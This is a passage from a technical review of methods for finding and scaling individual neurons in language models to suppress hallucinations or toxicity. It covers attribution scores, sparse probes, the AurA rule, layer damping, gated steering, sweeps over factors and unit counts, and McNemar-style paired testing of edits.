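where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The derivative is the rate at which P changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the activation gives an estimate of how far P would fall if the neuron were removed. For a scaling factor α, the estimated change in P is (α − 1)·A_j, so halving the activation should cost half the score. One backward pass through the model yields the derivatives for all neurons at once. They include the response of later layers to small changes, which CETT leaves out.

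The estimate treats the slope as constant, although it changes as the activation shrinks. In the earlier example, a neuron with an activation of 4 helps raise word A's probability to 73%. Its score is 0.47, and removing it lowers the probability by 0.53, so the estimate is fairly close. If A started 6 points ahead of B instead of 1, the score would be 0.006 but the drop would be 0.024, four times as large. Attribution therefore tends to underestimate a neuron's effect when the model assigns its answer a probability close to 1. Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the slope over several steps between zero and the actual activation, which requires several passes per example.

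The legal study averaged the scores over training examples for each of seven tasks. Three tasks were sets of multiple-choice questions about Chinese, US and Swiss law, and the other four covered mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. The study then took the top 0.5% of neurons for each task in each of seven models, between 1,305 and 9,338 neurons, and set them to zero on new examples. Accuracy on the task fell close to zero in most cases.

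A loss of legal or medical knowledge alone would not explain so complete a collapse. Qwen3-8B fell from 78.8% to 0% on the common-sense questions, which have two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The edited model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form, which suggests that many of the selected neurons are needed to answer questions on any subject.

The overlap between tasks supports this for some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 top neurons were the same for all seven tasks. In Qwen3-8B the number was 316 of 5,529, and in GPT-OSS-20B it was zero. Once the shared neurons were excluded, suppressing the rest mainly hurt performance on the task used to select them. Anyone planning an edit can do the same by also running the selection on an unrelated task and dropping the neurons that appear in both lists. Selecting fewer neurons may also limit the damage to the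 model, but it may have no effect. Accuracy barely changed when only the top 100 neurons were turned off, and fell clearly somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

Because P was the probability of the correct answer, the top neurons in this study help produce that answer and are not candidates for suppression. To find candidates, P has to be the probability of the unwanted text. Averaging can also hide relevant neurons, because a neuron that raises the probability of the unwanted text in half the examples and lowers it in the other half gets a score near zero.

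### Ranking units one at a time

A simpler approach scores each neuron separately. Researchers run the model on two kinds of text, such as true and made-up answers, and record each neuron's average activation on each text. The score can be the AUROC, the chance that the neuron's average activation is higher on a random text of one kind than on a random text of the other. A value of 0.5 means the neuron does not separate the two kinds, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The highest-scoring neurons form the set.

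Earlier work in this family identified "skill neurons", which Cavus and colleagues describe as units whose activations predict a task's labels. They report that similar tasks share more of these neurons than dissimilar ones. They also describe a study that found "safety neurons" by contrasting activations during generation. Intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons restored 90% of its safety behaviour. These neurons overlapped significantly with the ones that mattered for helpfulness, although the two groups showed different activation patterns. Because of this overlap, multiplying the shared neurons by one constant factor is likely to affect both behaviours.

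With so many candidates, some neurons will separate any two sets of texts by chance. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons. If all of them were unrelated to the behaviour and independent of each other, the best would still be expected to reach an AUROC of about 0.69 on 100 texts of each kind, or about 0.56 on 1,000. A ranking from a small sample therefore needs a check on new texts, or a comparison with shuffled labels, before anyone scales the top neurons.

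Single-unit ranking also differs from a sparse probe in how it handles similar neurons. Neurons whose activations rise and fall together get similar scores, so the top 50 may consist largely of one group. The extra neurons add almost nothing to a detector, but they can help with an edit because the selection covers more of the group. Single-unit ranking misses neurons that are informative only in combination with others.

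### Why a sparse selection is partly arbitrary

Suppose two neurons have CETT values that are always equal, and the probe fits best when their weights add up to 2. The L1 penalty does not distinguish between the ways of dividing this total:

| Weights | Prediction | L1 penalty | Squared (L2) penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | same | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | same | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | same | 2 | 4 |

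If two neurons are exact copies, the L1 penalty doesn't determine how the weight is split between them, so the result depends on details of the software. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but if two are strongly correlated, the L1 penalty tends to give all the weight to the one that fits the sample slightly better, and a different sample may favour the other. The elastic net includes a squared penalty because, for a given total weight, that penalty is lowest when the weights are equal.

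Cavus and colleagues measured how much this matters for H-neurons. They trained sparse probes on Gemma 3 4B with three question sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions), and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine). They then ran three diagnostics on each selection of neurons.

| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also selected by L2 ranking |
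|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had at least one close partner outside the selection. This fits the idea that the probe picks representatives of larger groups. But without a matching count for randomly chosen neurons, it is unclear whether H-neurons have more such partners than other neurons do.

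Cavus and colleagues measured stability by repeating the selection on five random resamples of the training data. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of neurons selected in both by the number selected in at least one. A value of 0.47 for sets of ten means two runs share about six neurons. Cavus and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.7, which none of the three selections reached, though the one for BioASQ came close. Resamples of one dataset share many examples, so selections from entirely new questions would probably agree less.

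The last column compares the sparse selection with an equally long list of the neurons that have the largest weights in a second probe, which uses only the squared penalty. Between 0% and 25% of the sparse selection also appeared in the second list. Some disagreement is expected because the squared penalty spreads a group's weight over all its members, which lowers each one's rank. The result does not show which list is better for editing, but it does mean that the choice of penalty largely determines which neurons get scaled.

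The probes still work as detectors, with AUROC on held-out examples of 0.811 for TriviaQA, 0.974 for BioASQ and 0.628 for NQ-Open. *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* also uses linear probing to select neurons and layers. Such a detector can use either of two interchangeable neurons, but an edit that scales only one leaves the other fully active. If ten neurons in a group contribute equally and in the same direction, setting one of them to zero removes only a tenth of the group's effect. A weak result after scaling only the selected neuron is therefore little evidence of what the group does.

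Adding the partners to the set could address this, but correlated CETT values show only that the neurons are active at the same times. If their output vectors w_j point in different directions, scaling the whole group may affect several unrelated behaviours. Comparing these vectors first takes almost no computation. It also helps to run the selection several times and start with the neurons that are selected repeatedly.

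These diagnostics apply to a pipeline that differs in two ways from the original by Cavus and colleagues. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so their probes may partly detect refusals. They also kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including any with negative weights. Higher activity in a negative-weight neuron is associated with correct answers, so anyone scaling down neurons to suppress errors should leave it out.

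### Whether a selection carries over to other material

Researchers usually select neurons on a convenient benchmark and hope to use them elsewhere. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on each of three sets of factual questions and tested it on the other two. The probes carried over to some extent, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. On NQ-Open, the TriviaQA probe did slightly better than NQ-Open's own probe (0.721 against 0.702).

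The selected neurons overlapped less than these scores suggest. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The NQ-Open probe still reached 0.809 on BioASQ, possibly because the two sets contain different members of the same correlated groups. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again for BioASQ in MedGemma, a medical version of the same model. It is a natural candidate for a single-neuron edit, which Cavus and colleagues did not try.

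A probe with a good AUROC can still classify answers poorly if its threshold does not fit the data. The BioASQ probe ranked TriviaQA answers better than chance (AUROC 0.626), but only about half of its yes-or-no classifications were correct, because it used the threshold learned on BioASQ. Someone who wants to scale neurons only when a probe flags a problem has to set the threshold again for the new material.

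Selections seem to hold up fairly well when the same model is trained further. Gao and colleagues trained probes on six chat models and applied them to the corresponding base models, where all scored above chance on three question sets. The H-neurons' weights had also changed less during chat training than those of most other neurons. The difference was large in Mistral-Small and modest in the Gemma and Llama models. A set chosen on one version of a model is therefore a reasonable starting point for the next version.

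Transfer between more distant tasks mostly failed. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi) trained sparse probes in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and the detection of vulnerable code. It used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested every probe in every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, and the gap appeared in all five models. Transfer between law and science was a partial exception, averaging 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Probes trained on code did barely better than chance in the other domains, but they were also weak on code itself (0.585).

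Some probes did worse than chance. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so the activity associated with errors in code was associated with correct answers in moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two domains have opposing mechanisms, and warn that suppressing neurons chosen in one domain could increase errors in another. However, when they set the neurons to zero, error rates in other domains hardly changed.

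This may have a simpler explanation. Most of these tasks offer only a few fixed answers, and the study counts any wrong choice as a hallucination. If a model says "yes" too often in one task and too rarely in another, neurons that are associated with "yes" will predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second. Some tests were also very small, the smallest with 26 cases, so a single extreme value is weak evidence. The study's score is z_j multiplied by the length of w_j, without dividing by the block's output. Unlike the CETT of Gao and colleagues, it has a sign and changes with the overall size of the activations, which may differ between domains.

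The comparison is cleaner in the citation study because the model, task and text stay the same. There, Chen and colleagues trained probes on the model's hidden vectors instead of on CETT. A probe for one field of a reference scored between 0.812 and 0.922 on that field, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Neurons selected for wrong authors therefore predict wrong titles poorly, even within the same reference.

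The form of the prompt also affects the selection. Vaddi and Vaddi ran their selection a second time after telling the models to think step by step. On general-knowledge questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in one model and rose from 71 to 171 in another. Anyone who plans to scale neurons in a model that reasons before it answers should therefore select them on text that contains such reasoning, with the same subjects and prompt format as the intended use.

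## How the strength is set

A selection method yields a list of units, but not the factor to multiply them by. Chen and colleagues tried 0 and 0.5 on their citation neurons, and Gao and colleagues tried factors from 0 to 3. Other researchers compute the strength from how well each unit predicts the behaviour, from how each layer responds to it, or from the text the model is processing. With any of these methods, the result also depends on how many units are scaled.

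### Trying several factors on held-out data

The most direct method is a sweep over several scaling factors. Researchers run the model at each factor on prompts they did not use to select the units, and measure both the unwanted behaviour and the damage to the model's other behaviour. They then choose the factor that gives the least unwanted behaviour while keeping the damage below a fixed limit.

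Without such a limit, a sweep may favour settings that wreck the model. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) gives an extreme example from editing the weights directly. At the highest strength, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's answers that a safety classifier flagged fell from 39.8% to zero, but perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297. The classifier flagged nothing because the text was incoherent. The same strength also broke Gemma 2 2B, but its share of flagged answers rose by 21 percentage points.

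Researchers choose the limits on how much a model's general performance may worsen, and the choice affects the result. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) let perplexity on Wikipedia text rise by at most 5% and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fall by at most 3%. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), a study of neurons that detect toxic text, let perplexity rise by up to 2 points when tuning how many neurons to set to zero. Perplexity rose by 1.94 in Llama 2, so a stricter limit would have ruled out that setting and probably led to a smaller drop in toxicity.

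An edit can seriously damage a model while barely raising its perplexity. One of the edits that Suau and colleagues made to Falcon-7B raised perplexity by only 0.52, but the model's score on TriviaQA fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of the drop came from the scoring, which required an exact match. For example, the edited model wrote "The Orioles come from Baltimore" where the unedited model wrote "Baltimore". When the researchers also accepted answers that contained the unedited model's answer, the drop shrank from 15.5 points to about 9, which is still large.

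How the unwanted behaviour is measured matters just as much. Beniwal and Singh scored the same answers with two safety classifiers. For the unedited Llama model, Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of answers and PolyGuard flagged 37.8%. Sometimes an edit improved the score on one classifier but not on the other, so a sweep that uses only one could lead to a setting that scores poorly on the other.

### Why a stronger edit is not always better

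Even if a factor of 0.5 helps, 0.25 may not help more. For a single neuron in the last layer, the word it pushes up the most always loses probability as the factor α falls, but the desired word may gain at first and then lose. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the score of a made-up name and 1.5 to the score of the correct name, and subtracts 2 from the score of an unrelated word. With the neuron intact, the three scores are 6, 5.5 and 3.

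| α | Made-up name | Correct name | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 48% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 42% | 47% |
| 0 | 4% | 26% | 71% |

With greedy decoding, the model writes the correct name when the neuron is scaled by 0.75 or 0.5. At 0.25, it writes the unrelated word because the neuron is too weak to suppress it. Someone who tested only factors of 1 and 0 would conclude that scaling the neuron cannot correct the name.

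The general rule follows from the softmax function. If the neuron adds α·c_w to the score of each word w, and one ignores the final normalisation, then

d ln P(w)/dα = c_w − Σ_v P(v)·c_v

The sum is the neuron's average contribution over the vocabulary, weighted by each word's current probability. This average never falls as α rises, so the slope can change from positive to negative only once, and each word's probability has at most one peak.

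An edit to many neurons in several layers has no such guarantee. Later layers may compensate for a small change but not a large one, and some of the selected neurons may have been suppressing the unwanted behaviour. In MPT-7B, an open model from MosaicML, Suau and colleagues found that setting a small number of toxicity neurons to zero reduced toxicity. When they zeroed more than about 2,000, toxicity began to rise again, along with perplexity.

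Results were even less regular in a sweep that amplified attention heads instead of suppressing them. *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2025) tested Llama 2 on StoryCloze, where the model chooses between two endings of a short story. The unedited model scored 65%. With 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 heads amplified at the same fixed strength, it scored 14%, 10%, 80%, 74% and 73%. Scores far below 50% on a two-option task suggest that the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Stopping the sweep at four heads would have missed the improvement at six and above.

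These irregularities are a reason to try many settings, but the best result in a large sweep tends to overstate that setting's true effect. Suppose 66 settings all have the same true effect, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best-looking setting would be expected to appear almost 5 points better than the average. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because every setting is tested on the same prompts and the errors are therefore correlated. The winning setting still needs to be measured on prompts that the sweep did not use.

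### A factor from each unit's predictive power

Suau and colleagues also developed a rule, called AurA, that requires no sweep. It treats every unit as a detector of toxic text and turns the detector's AUROC into a factor:

α_j = 1 − 2(AUROC_j − 0.5)

The rule scales down every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. A unit with an AUROC of 0.6 is multiplied by 0.8, and one with an AUROC of 0.9 by 0.2. Only a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, would be set to zero. In the models examined, the smallest factor was between about 0.2 and 0.3.

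To compute the AUROC, the researchers ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia and took the unit's highest value within each comment. Their units are the outputs of all linear layers outside the attention blocks, before any nonlinear function, so they differ slightly from neurons defined at the down-projection. GPT-2's nonlinear function is GELU, and halving an input of 2 lowers its output from 1.95 to 0.84, a cut of 57% instead of 50%. Multiplying the unit's row of the weight matrix and its bias by α_j can also build the edit into the weights.

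About half of all units unrelated to toxicity will have an AUROC slightly above 0.5 by chance, and AurA scales these down too. With 500 comments of one kind and 2,000 of the other, AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the affected units get an average factor of about 0.98, which is nearly harmless. With only 50 comments of each kind, the average factor would be about 0.91, so anyone using the rule on a small dataset should consider leaving out units with an AUROC close to 0.5.

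The main test measured toxicity as the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. On MPT-7B, Suau and colleagues compared AurA with setting units to zero and with multiplying them all by the same factor:

| Edit | Units covered | Toxicity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 33.3% | – |
| Zeroing | best number from a sweep | 1.1 times lower | 0.06 |
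| Zeroing | all with AUROC above 0.5 | – | model breaks down |
| Constant factor | best number and factor from a sweep | 2.3 times lower | 0.92 |
| Constant factor | all with AUROC above 0.5 | – | model breaks down |
| AurA | all with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 times lower | 0.34 |

A constant factor of 0.5 on a well-chosen number of units reduced toxicity more than AurA did, but it also raised perplexity more. AurA's advantage is that it came fairly close to that reduction without a search over two settings, the factor and the number of units. Applying a constant factor to all units that score above 0.5 broke the model, but this can be true only for the factors tested, since a factor close enough to 1 changes almost nothing.

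Results on other models were mixed. The table below gives the toxicity of seven models unedited, with the best number of units zeroed, and with AurA.

| Model | Unedited | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38.2% | 34.8% | 28.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2% | 34.6% | 18.0% |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5% | 38.9% | 24.3% |
| MPT-7B | 33.3% | 29.0% | 18.7% |
| MPT-30B | 39.2% | 34.1% | 24.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9% | 13.1% | 21.8% |
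| Mistral 7B | 38.0% | 10.3% | 17.3% |

In the first five models, AurA clearly beat zeroing. In Llama 2 and Mistral, zeroing removed more toxicity and raised perplexity slightly less. But zeroing lowered Llama 2's average score on five question-answering and common-sense tests from 52.9% to 48.9%, while the score with AurA was 53.1%. The best constant factor was 0 in Mistral, while 0.5 was a good compromise in the other models.

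Suau and colleagues suspect that the architecture explains the difference, because Llama 2 and Mistral have gated feed-forward blocks and the other five models do not. They did not test this. The models in which Gao and colleagues studied H-neurons are also gated, so if the explanation is right, the results on ungated models would be a poor reason to prefer AurA over stronger suppression for those models.

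Because AurA measures only how well a unit predicts toxic text, it would turn off a unit that detects such text perfectly but has no influence on what the model writes. It would barely scale down a unit that contributes to toxic text but also activates on many harmless sentences.

### A factor from each layer's contribution

Beniwal and Singh scale whole blocks instead of single neurons. They run the model on toxic and neutral prompts and, for each layer, compute the difference Δ between the average activation vectors. Layers where the absolute entries of Δ have the largest sum count as toxic. A hook then multiplies the entire output of the attention block, the feed-forward block or both in these layers. The paper gives three rules for the factor, each with a strength s between 0 and 1:

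| Rule | Factor | Result for s = 0.8 and c/c_max = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | 1 − s | 0.2 |
| Damping | 1 − s/2 | 0.6 |
| Adaptive | 1 − s·c/c_max | 0.8 |

In the adaptive rule, c is a layer's contribution score and c_max is the highest score among the selected layers. The layer with the highest score gets the same factor as under deactivation, here 0.2, and the others are scaled down less. All three rules raise any factor below a fixed floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.3, for example, the 0.2 would become 0.3.

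The contribution score measures how concentrated the toxic signal in a layer is, not how large it is. The score is the share of the total absolute difference that comes from the top 10% of the entries. This share is always at least 10%, and it is about 26% if the entries of Δ follow a normal distribution. A ratio as low as 0.25 is therefore possible only if c_max is at least 40%. If most layers have similar shares, the adaptive rule gives those layers factors close to the one for deactivation.

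This may explain a result that contradicts the paper's own text. The text describes damping and adaptive scaling as reliable ways to avoid the large rise in perplexity that deactivation can cause. The table of results supports this for damping but not for the adaptive rule. The following figures show how many times higher perplexity was after the edit, on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences paired with neutral rewrites:

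| Model and blocks scaled | Deactivation | Damping | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, feed-forward | 10.4 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, both | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, attention | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

These combinations had some of the largest changes. Perplexity changed much less in most others, and in some it fell. Small changes mean little because the unedited model's perplexity also varies between rows of the paper's table, from 7.65 to 32.46 for Gemma 2 2B on ParaDetox. Also, half of the prompts were toxic, and higher perplexity on toxic text may be what the edit should achieve. Suau and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by measuring perplexity separately on Wikipedia and on toxic comments.

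Beniwal and Singh report that deactivation and damping each reduced toxicity by 25% on average, but they do not break this figure down by model or rule. If the averages are really equal, damping is the better choice because it did less damage. The evidence does not show that the adaptive rule improves on a constant factor.

### A strength that changes with the text

A constant factor applies to every token, including the many where the unwanted behaviour is not at issue. Several methods try to make the strength depend on the text, but they differ in what they vary.

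The method of Wang, Yang and Peng, called SADI, is less adaptive than its name suggests. It compares activations on correct and incorrect answers, finds the K units with the largest average difference, and updates the activations A of a new input by

A′ = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

where M is 1 for the selected units and 0 for the rest. For a selected unit this is simply A′ = (1 + δ)A. The factor is the same for every input, and only the amount added varies, as it does whenever a unit is multiplied by a constant. As δ is positive, SADI always amplifies. A suppression version would need a δ between −1 and 0, which the researchers did not test.

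Their comparison is still informative, because it sets scaling against an edit that adds the same vector for every input. In both versions they edited attention heads in Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Unedited | Fixed vector | Scaling | Scaling random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 70.8% | 71.2% | 78.8% | 72.4% |
| StoryCloze | 65.1% | 69.4% | 79.8% | 71.9% |
| Winogrande | 50.9% | 52.6% | 53.0% | 52.9% |
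| SST2 | 88.6% | 91.4% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| TriviaQA | 41.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 42.9% |

Scaling did better than the fixed vector on all five tasks, but the gain was large only on COPA and StoryCloze, where the model picks the more plausible of two options. On Winogrande and SST2, scaling random heads worked almost as well as scaling the selected ones. The comparison with the fixed vector is fair only if δ was tuned separately for each edit. The vector is an average difference between activations, which is usually smaller than the activations, so the same δ would make it a weaker edit.

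Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues do vary the strength itself. For each layer they train a logistic regression, here called a gate, to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text. While the model runs, the gate reads each token's vector t and returns a number h between 0 and 1. The new vector is a mixture of the original and the edited one:

t′ = (1 − h)·t + h·T(t)

where T is any edit. If the gate returns 0, the token stays as it was, and if it returns 1, the edit applies in full. Training took only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. Since nobody had labelled individual tokens, the researchers trained each gate on the average vector of a sentence and then applied it to single tokens. With so few examples, they first reduced each vector to its five main directions of variation, to keep the gate from fitting noise.

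The gate was tested with three steering methods that edit the output of the attention blocks. CAA adds a fixed vector, ITI shifts activations along a direction found by a classifier, and LinEAS scales and shifts every coordinate by amounts learned through gradient descent. For each method and model, the overall strength was the one that gave the lowest toxicity within the limits on perplexity and MMLU. The table shows toxicity without and with the gate.

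| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% → 8.6% | 4.5% → 3.5% | 14.2% → 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% → 11.8% | 7.0% → 3.2% | 18.8% → 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% → 4.0% | 6.5% → 2.3% | 15.6% → 12.8% |

The gate helped in all nine cases. It mostly leaves neutral text unchanged, so a stronger edit can be used within the same limits. In a deliberately harmless demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening "Once upon a time". The unedited model told a story about an old man in a forest. With a constant CAA edit, the model wrote about creating an instance of a programming class. With the gate, it again told a story about an old man, now with many children, even though the overall strength was twice as high.

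None of these experiments suppressed selected neurons, but the formula carries over directly. If T multiplies a unit by α, the mixture gives each token its own factor:

α_token = 1 − h·(1 − α)

With α = 0.25, a token with a gate value of 0.1 gets a factor of 0.925, and one with a gate value of 0.9 gets 0.325. The extra computation is small, about two operations per entry of the token's vector in each edited layer.

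The gate is another component that can fail. If it cannot distinguish the two kinds of text, it returns values near 0.5 everywhere, and the edit is applied at a constant strength of about half. If it detects toxic insults but not a polite threat, the threat passes unedited. Probes for hallucinations often transfer poorly between subjects, so a hallucination gate would probably need examples from every subject the model will be used for.

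### The number of units

All of these methods also depend on how many units they cover. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied this number in *RACE* while keeping the factor at 0. RACE ranks neurons by how consistently they add to their block's output on a given kind of text. They ranked the feed-forward neurons of Qwen3-4B on Python exercises from the MBPP+ benchmark and excluded those that also ranked high on Wikipedia text. They then set the top remaining neurons in each of the 36 layers to zero and tested the model on HumanEval+, a separate set of 164 programming problems.

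| Share of each layer set to zero | Neurons per layer | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.5% |
| 0.10% | about 10 | 82.9% |
| 0.25% | about 24 | 75.6% |
| 0.50% | about 49 | 40.2% |
| 0.75% | about 73 | 23.2% |
| 1.00% | about 97 | 1.2% |

With the factor held at its most extreme value, the model solved one fewer problem out of 164 when 10 neurons per layer were scaled down, and only two problems in total when 97 were. The score fell most steeply between 0.25% and 0.50% of neurons, dropping 35 points, so testing only 0.10% and 1.00% would reveal very little about what happens in between.

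The aim here was to check that the neurons matter for a useful ability by breaking it. Someone suppressing an unwanted behaviour would instead look for a setting that reduces it and leaves other abilities intact. At 1.00%, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 94.4% to 85.4%, and its score on competition mathematics fell from 87.3% to 75.1%. General knowledge, measured on a corrected version of MMLU called MMLU-Redux, did not get worse. A 5-point limit on the loss in mathematics would have ruled out this setting.

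The effect of scaling down a given number of neurons depends on how they were selected. When Wang, Liu and colleagues skipped the comparison with Wikipedia text, setting five neurons per layer to zero reduced the HumanEval+ score to 0%, but the MBPP+ score fell only from 82.3% to 74.3%. A model that had lost the ability to program should fail both tests, so the cause may have been something narrower, such as the format of the answers. In another variant, they kept the comparison and the 1.00% setting but ranked neurons only by their activity at the first token of each answer. The HumanEval+ score then fell only to 76.8%.

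The number of neurons needed also depends on the behaviour. Scaling down ten neurons per layer barely affected HumanEval+, but it was enough to change the model's coding style. The researchers ranked neurons using 1,000 Python statements containing comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops. When they set the top ten per layer to zero, the number of MBPP+ answers that used a comprehension fell from 55 to 16. Of these 16 answers, 87.5% were correct, compared with 92.7% of the original 55. These figures leave out the answers that no longer used comprehensions, so they do not measure the effect on the model's programming overall.

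The effect of a given percentage also differs between models. In OLMo-3.1-32B, setting 1% of each layer's feed-forward neurons to zero lowered the MATH-500 score from 86.4% to 56.8%, and 5% was needed to lower it to 6.7%. At 5%, the MMLU-Redux score also fell, from 84.7% to 77.8%.

### Trading strength against number

The two settings partly substitute for each other. A simplified calculation shows why it can be better to weaken many units than to remove a few. Suppose each of k units contributes the same amount a to the unwanted behaviour, and removing it also disturbs the rest of the model's output by an amount b, in a direction unrelated to the disturbances from the other units. Scaling all k units by α then gives

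benefit = (1 − α)·k·a

squared disturbance = (1 − α)²·k·b²

Setting 10 units to zero has the same benefit as halving 20, but the squared disturbance is 10b² instead of 5b². If the units differ in a but not in b, making each reduction 1 − α_j proportional to a_j minimizes the disturbance for a given benefit. AurA has this form, but uses predictive power in place of the unknown contribution a_j.

The results on MPT-7B are consistent with this. Zeroing more than about 2,000 units made toxicity worse, while a factor of 0.5 still worked with up to about 4,000 units and reduced toxicity much further. When Suau and colleagues halved randomly chosen units instead, perplexity rose and toxicity hardly changed, so spreading the edit over more units helps only if the added units are relevant. Lower-ranked units contribute less to the behaviour, but scaling them down disturbs the text just as much. The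 calculation also fails when the disturbances point in the same direction, and it cannot explain why zeroing worked best in Mistral.

### Choosing both together

Because the best factor depends on the number of units, tuning one after the other can miss the best combination. A reasonable procedure is the following:

1. Decide how to measure the unwanted behaviour and how much damage is acceptable before running any edit. The damage measures should include perplexity on ordinary text and at least one task with factual answers.
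2. Divide the prompts into three sets, for selecting units, for tuning the edit and for the final measurement.
3. Rank the units, and remove those that also rank high on unrelated text.
4. Set up a coarse grid, for example 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 units with factors of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Measure perplexity first, since this requires no text generation, and discard every combination that exceeds the limit.
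5. Generate answers for the remaining combinations, with the decoding rule intended for actual use. Read some of the answers, because a classifier may score incoherent text as harmless.
6. Choose a combination whose neighbours in the grid also work, even if an isolated one scores slightly higher, and try a few finer steps around it. Where the score changes steeply between neighbours, small differences in the prompts may change the result.
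7. Test AurA as one more candidate. If the chosen edit works but damages unrelated text, add a gate and repeat the comparison under the same limits.
8. Measure the final choice once on the third set of prompts. For a different model, start again from the ranking.

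## How to test whether the edit did what was intended

The rate of made-up answers may fall after an edit because the selected units were producing those answers. It may also fall because the model refuses more often, writes text that the scorer misreads, or reacts as it would to any disturbance of the same size. Most checks that separate these explanations compare two versions of the model on the same prompts, so it helps to know first how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

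### Paired tests and the number of prompts

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without the edit and again with it, and the number of made-up answers falls from 300 to 280. Sorting the questions by both results gives this table:

| | Made up with the edit | Correct with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Made up without the edit | 250 | 50 |
| Correct without the edit | 30 | 670 |

McNemar's test uses only the 80 questions whose result changed. If the edit made no difference on balance, an answer would be as likely to get worse as to get better, so one would expect about 40 of each. With b improved answers and c worsened ones, the test statistic is

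(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this drop is significant (p ≈ 0.025). Treating the two runs as separate samples would give p ≈ 0.32, because differences in difficulty between questions would then count as noise.

Pairing helps less when the edit changes many answers. If the edit improved 160 answers and worsened 140, the net gain would still be 20 questions, but the statistic would be only 1.3.

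The number of prompts needed therefore depends on d, the share of prompts whose result changes in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size δ at the 5% level, it is roughly

n ≈ 7.85·d / δ²

For a change of 2 points, δ is 0.02:

| Share of prompts whose result changes | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 980 |
| 10% | about 1,960 |
| 20% | about 3,920 |
| 30% | about 5,890 |

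In the example, d is 8%, so the test needs about 1,570 questions. With 1,000 questions, a true drop of 2 points would be statistically significant about 60% of the time. Without pairing, the test would need about 8,100 questions for each version of the model. Detecting a change of 1 point requires four times as many questions as detecting a change of 2 points.

Small studies can therefore detect only large effects. If the edit changes the outcome on 20 of 100 prompts, the smallest net change one can reliably detect is about 12.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues had samples no larger than this and saw changes of only 7 or 8 points. Their results are also hard to pair by reference, because a model that lists references from memory may list different ones after the edit, but one can pair the results by topic instead.

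Answers sampled for the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the analysis should average them or treat them as one group rather than count each as an independent observation.

### The random control

Setting the factor to 1 is a useful check before running any control. With greedy decoding, the hooked model should then write the same text as the unedited one, and any difference points to an error in the code. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study of made-up answers in medical question answering, included a similar setting, with the intervention strength at zero.

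The first test is to scale the same number of randomly chosen units by the same factor. If this reduces made-up answers just as much, the choice of units did not matter. The random units should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because activation size and the response of later layers both depend on depth.

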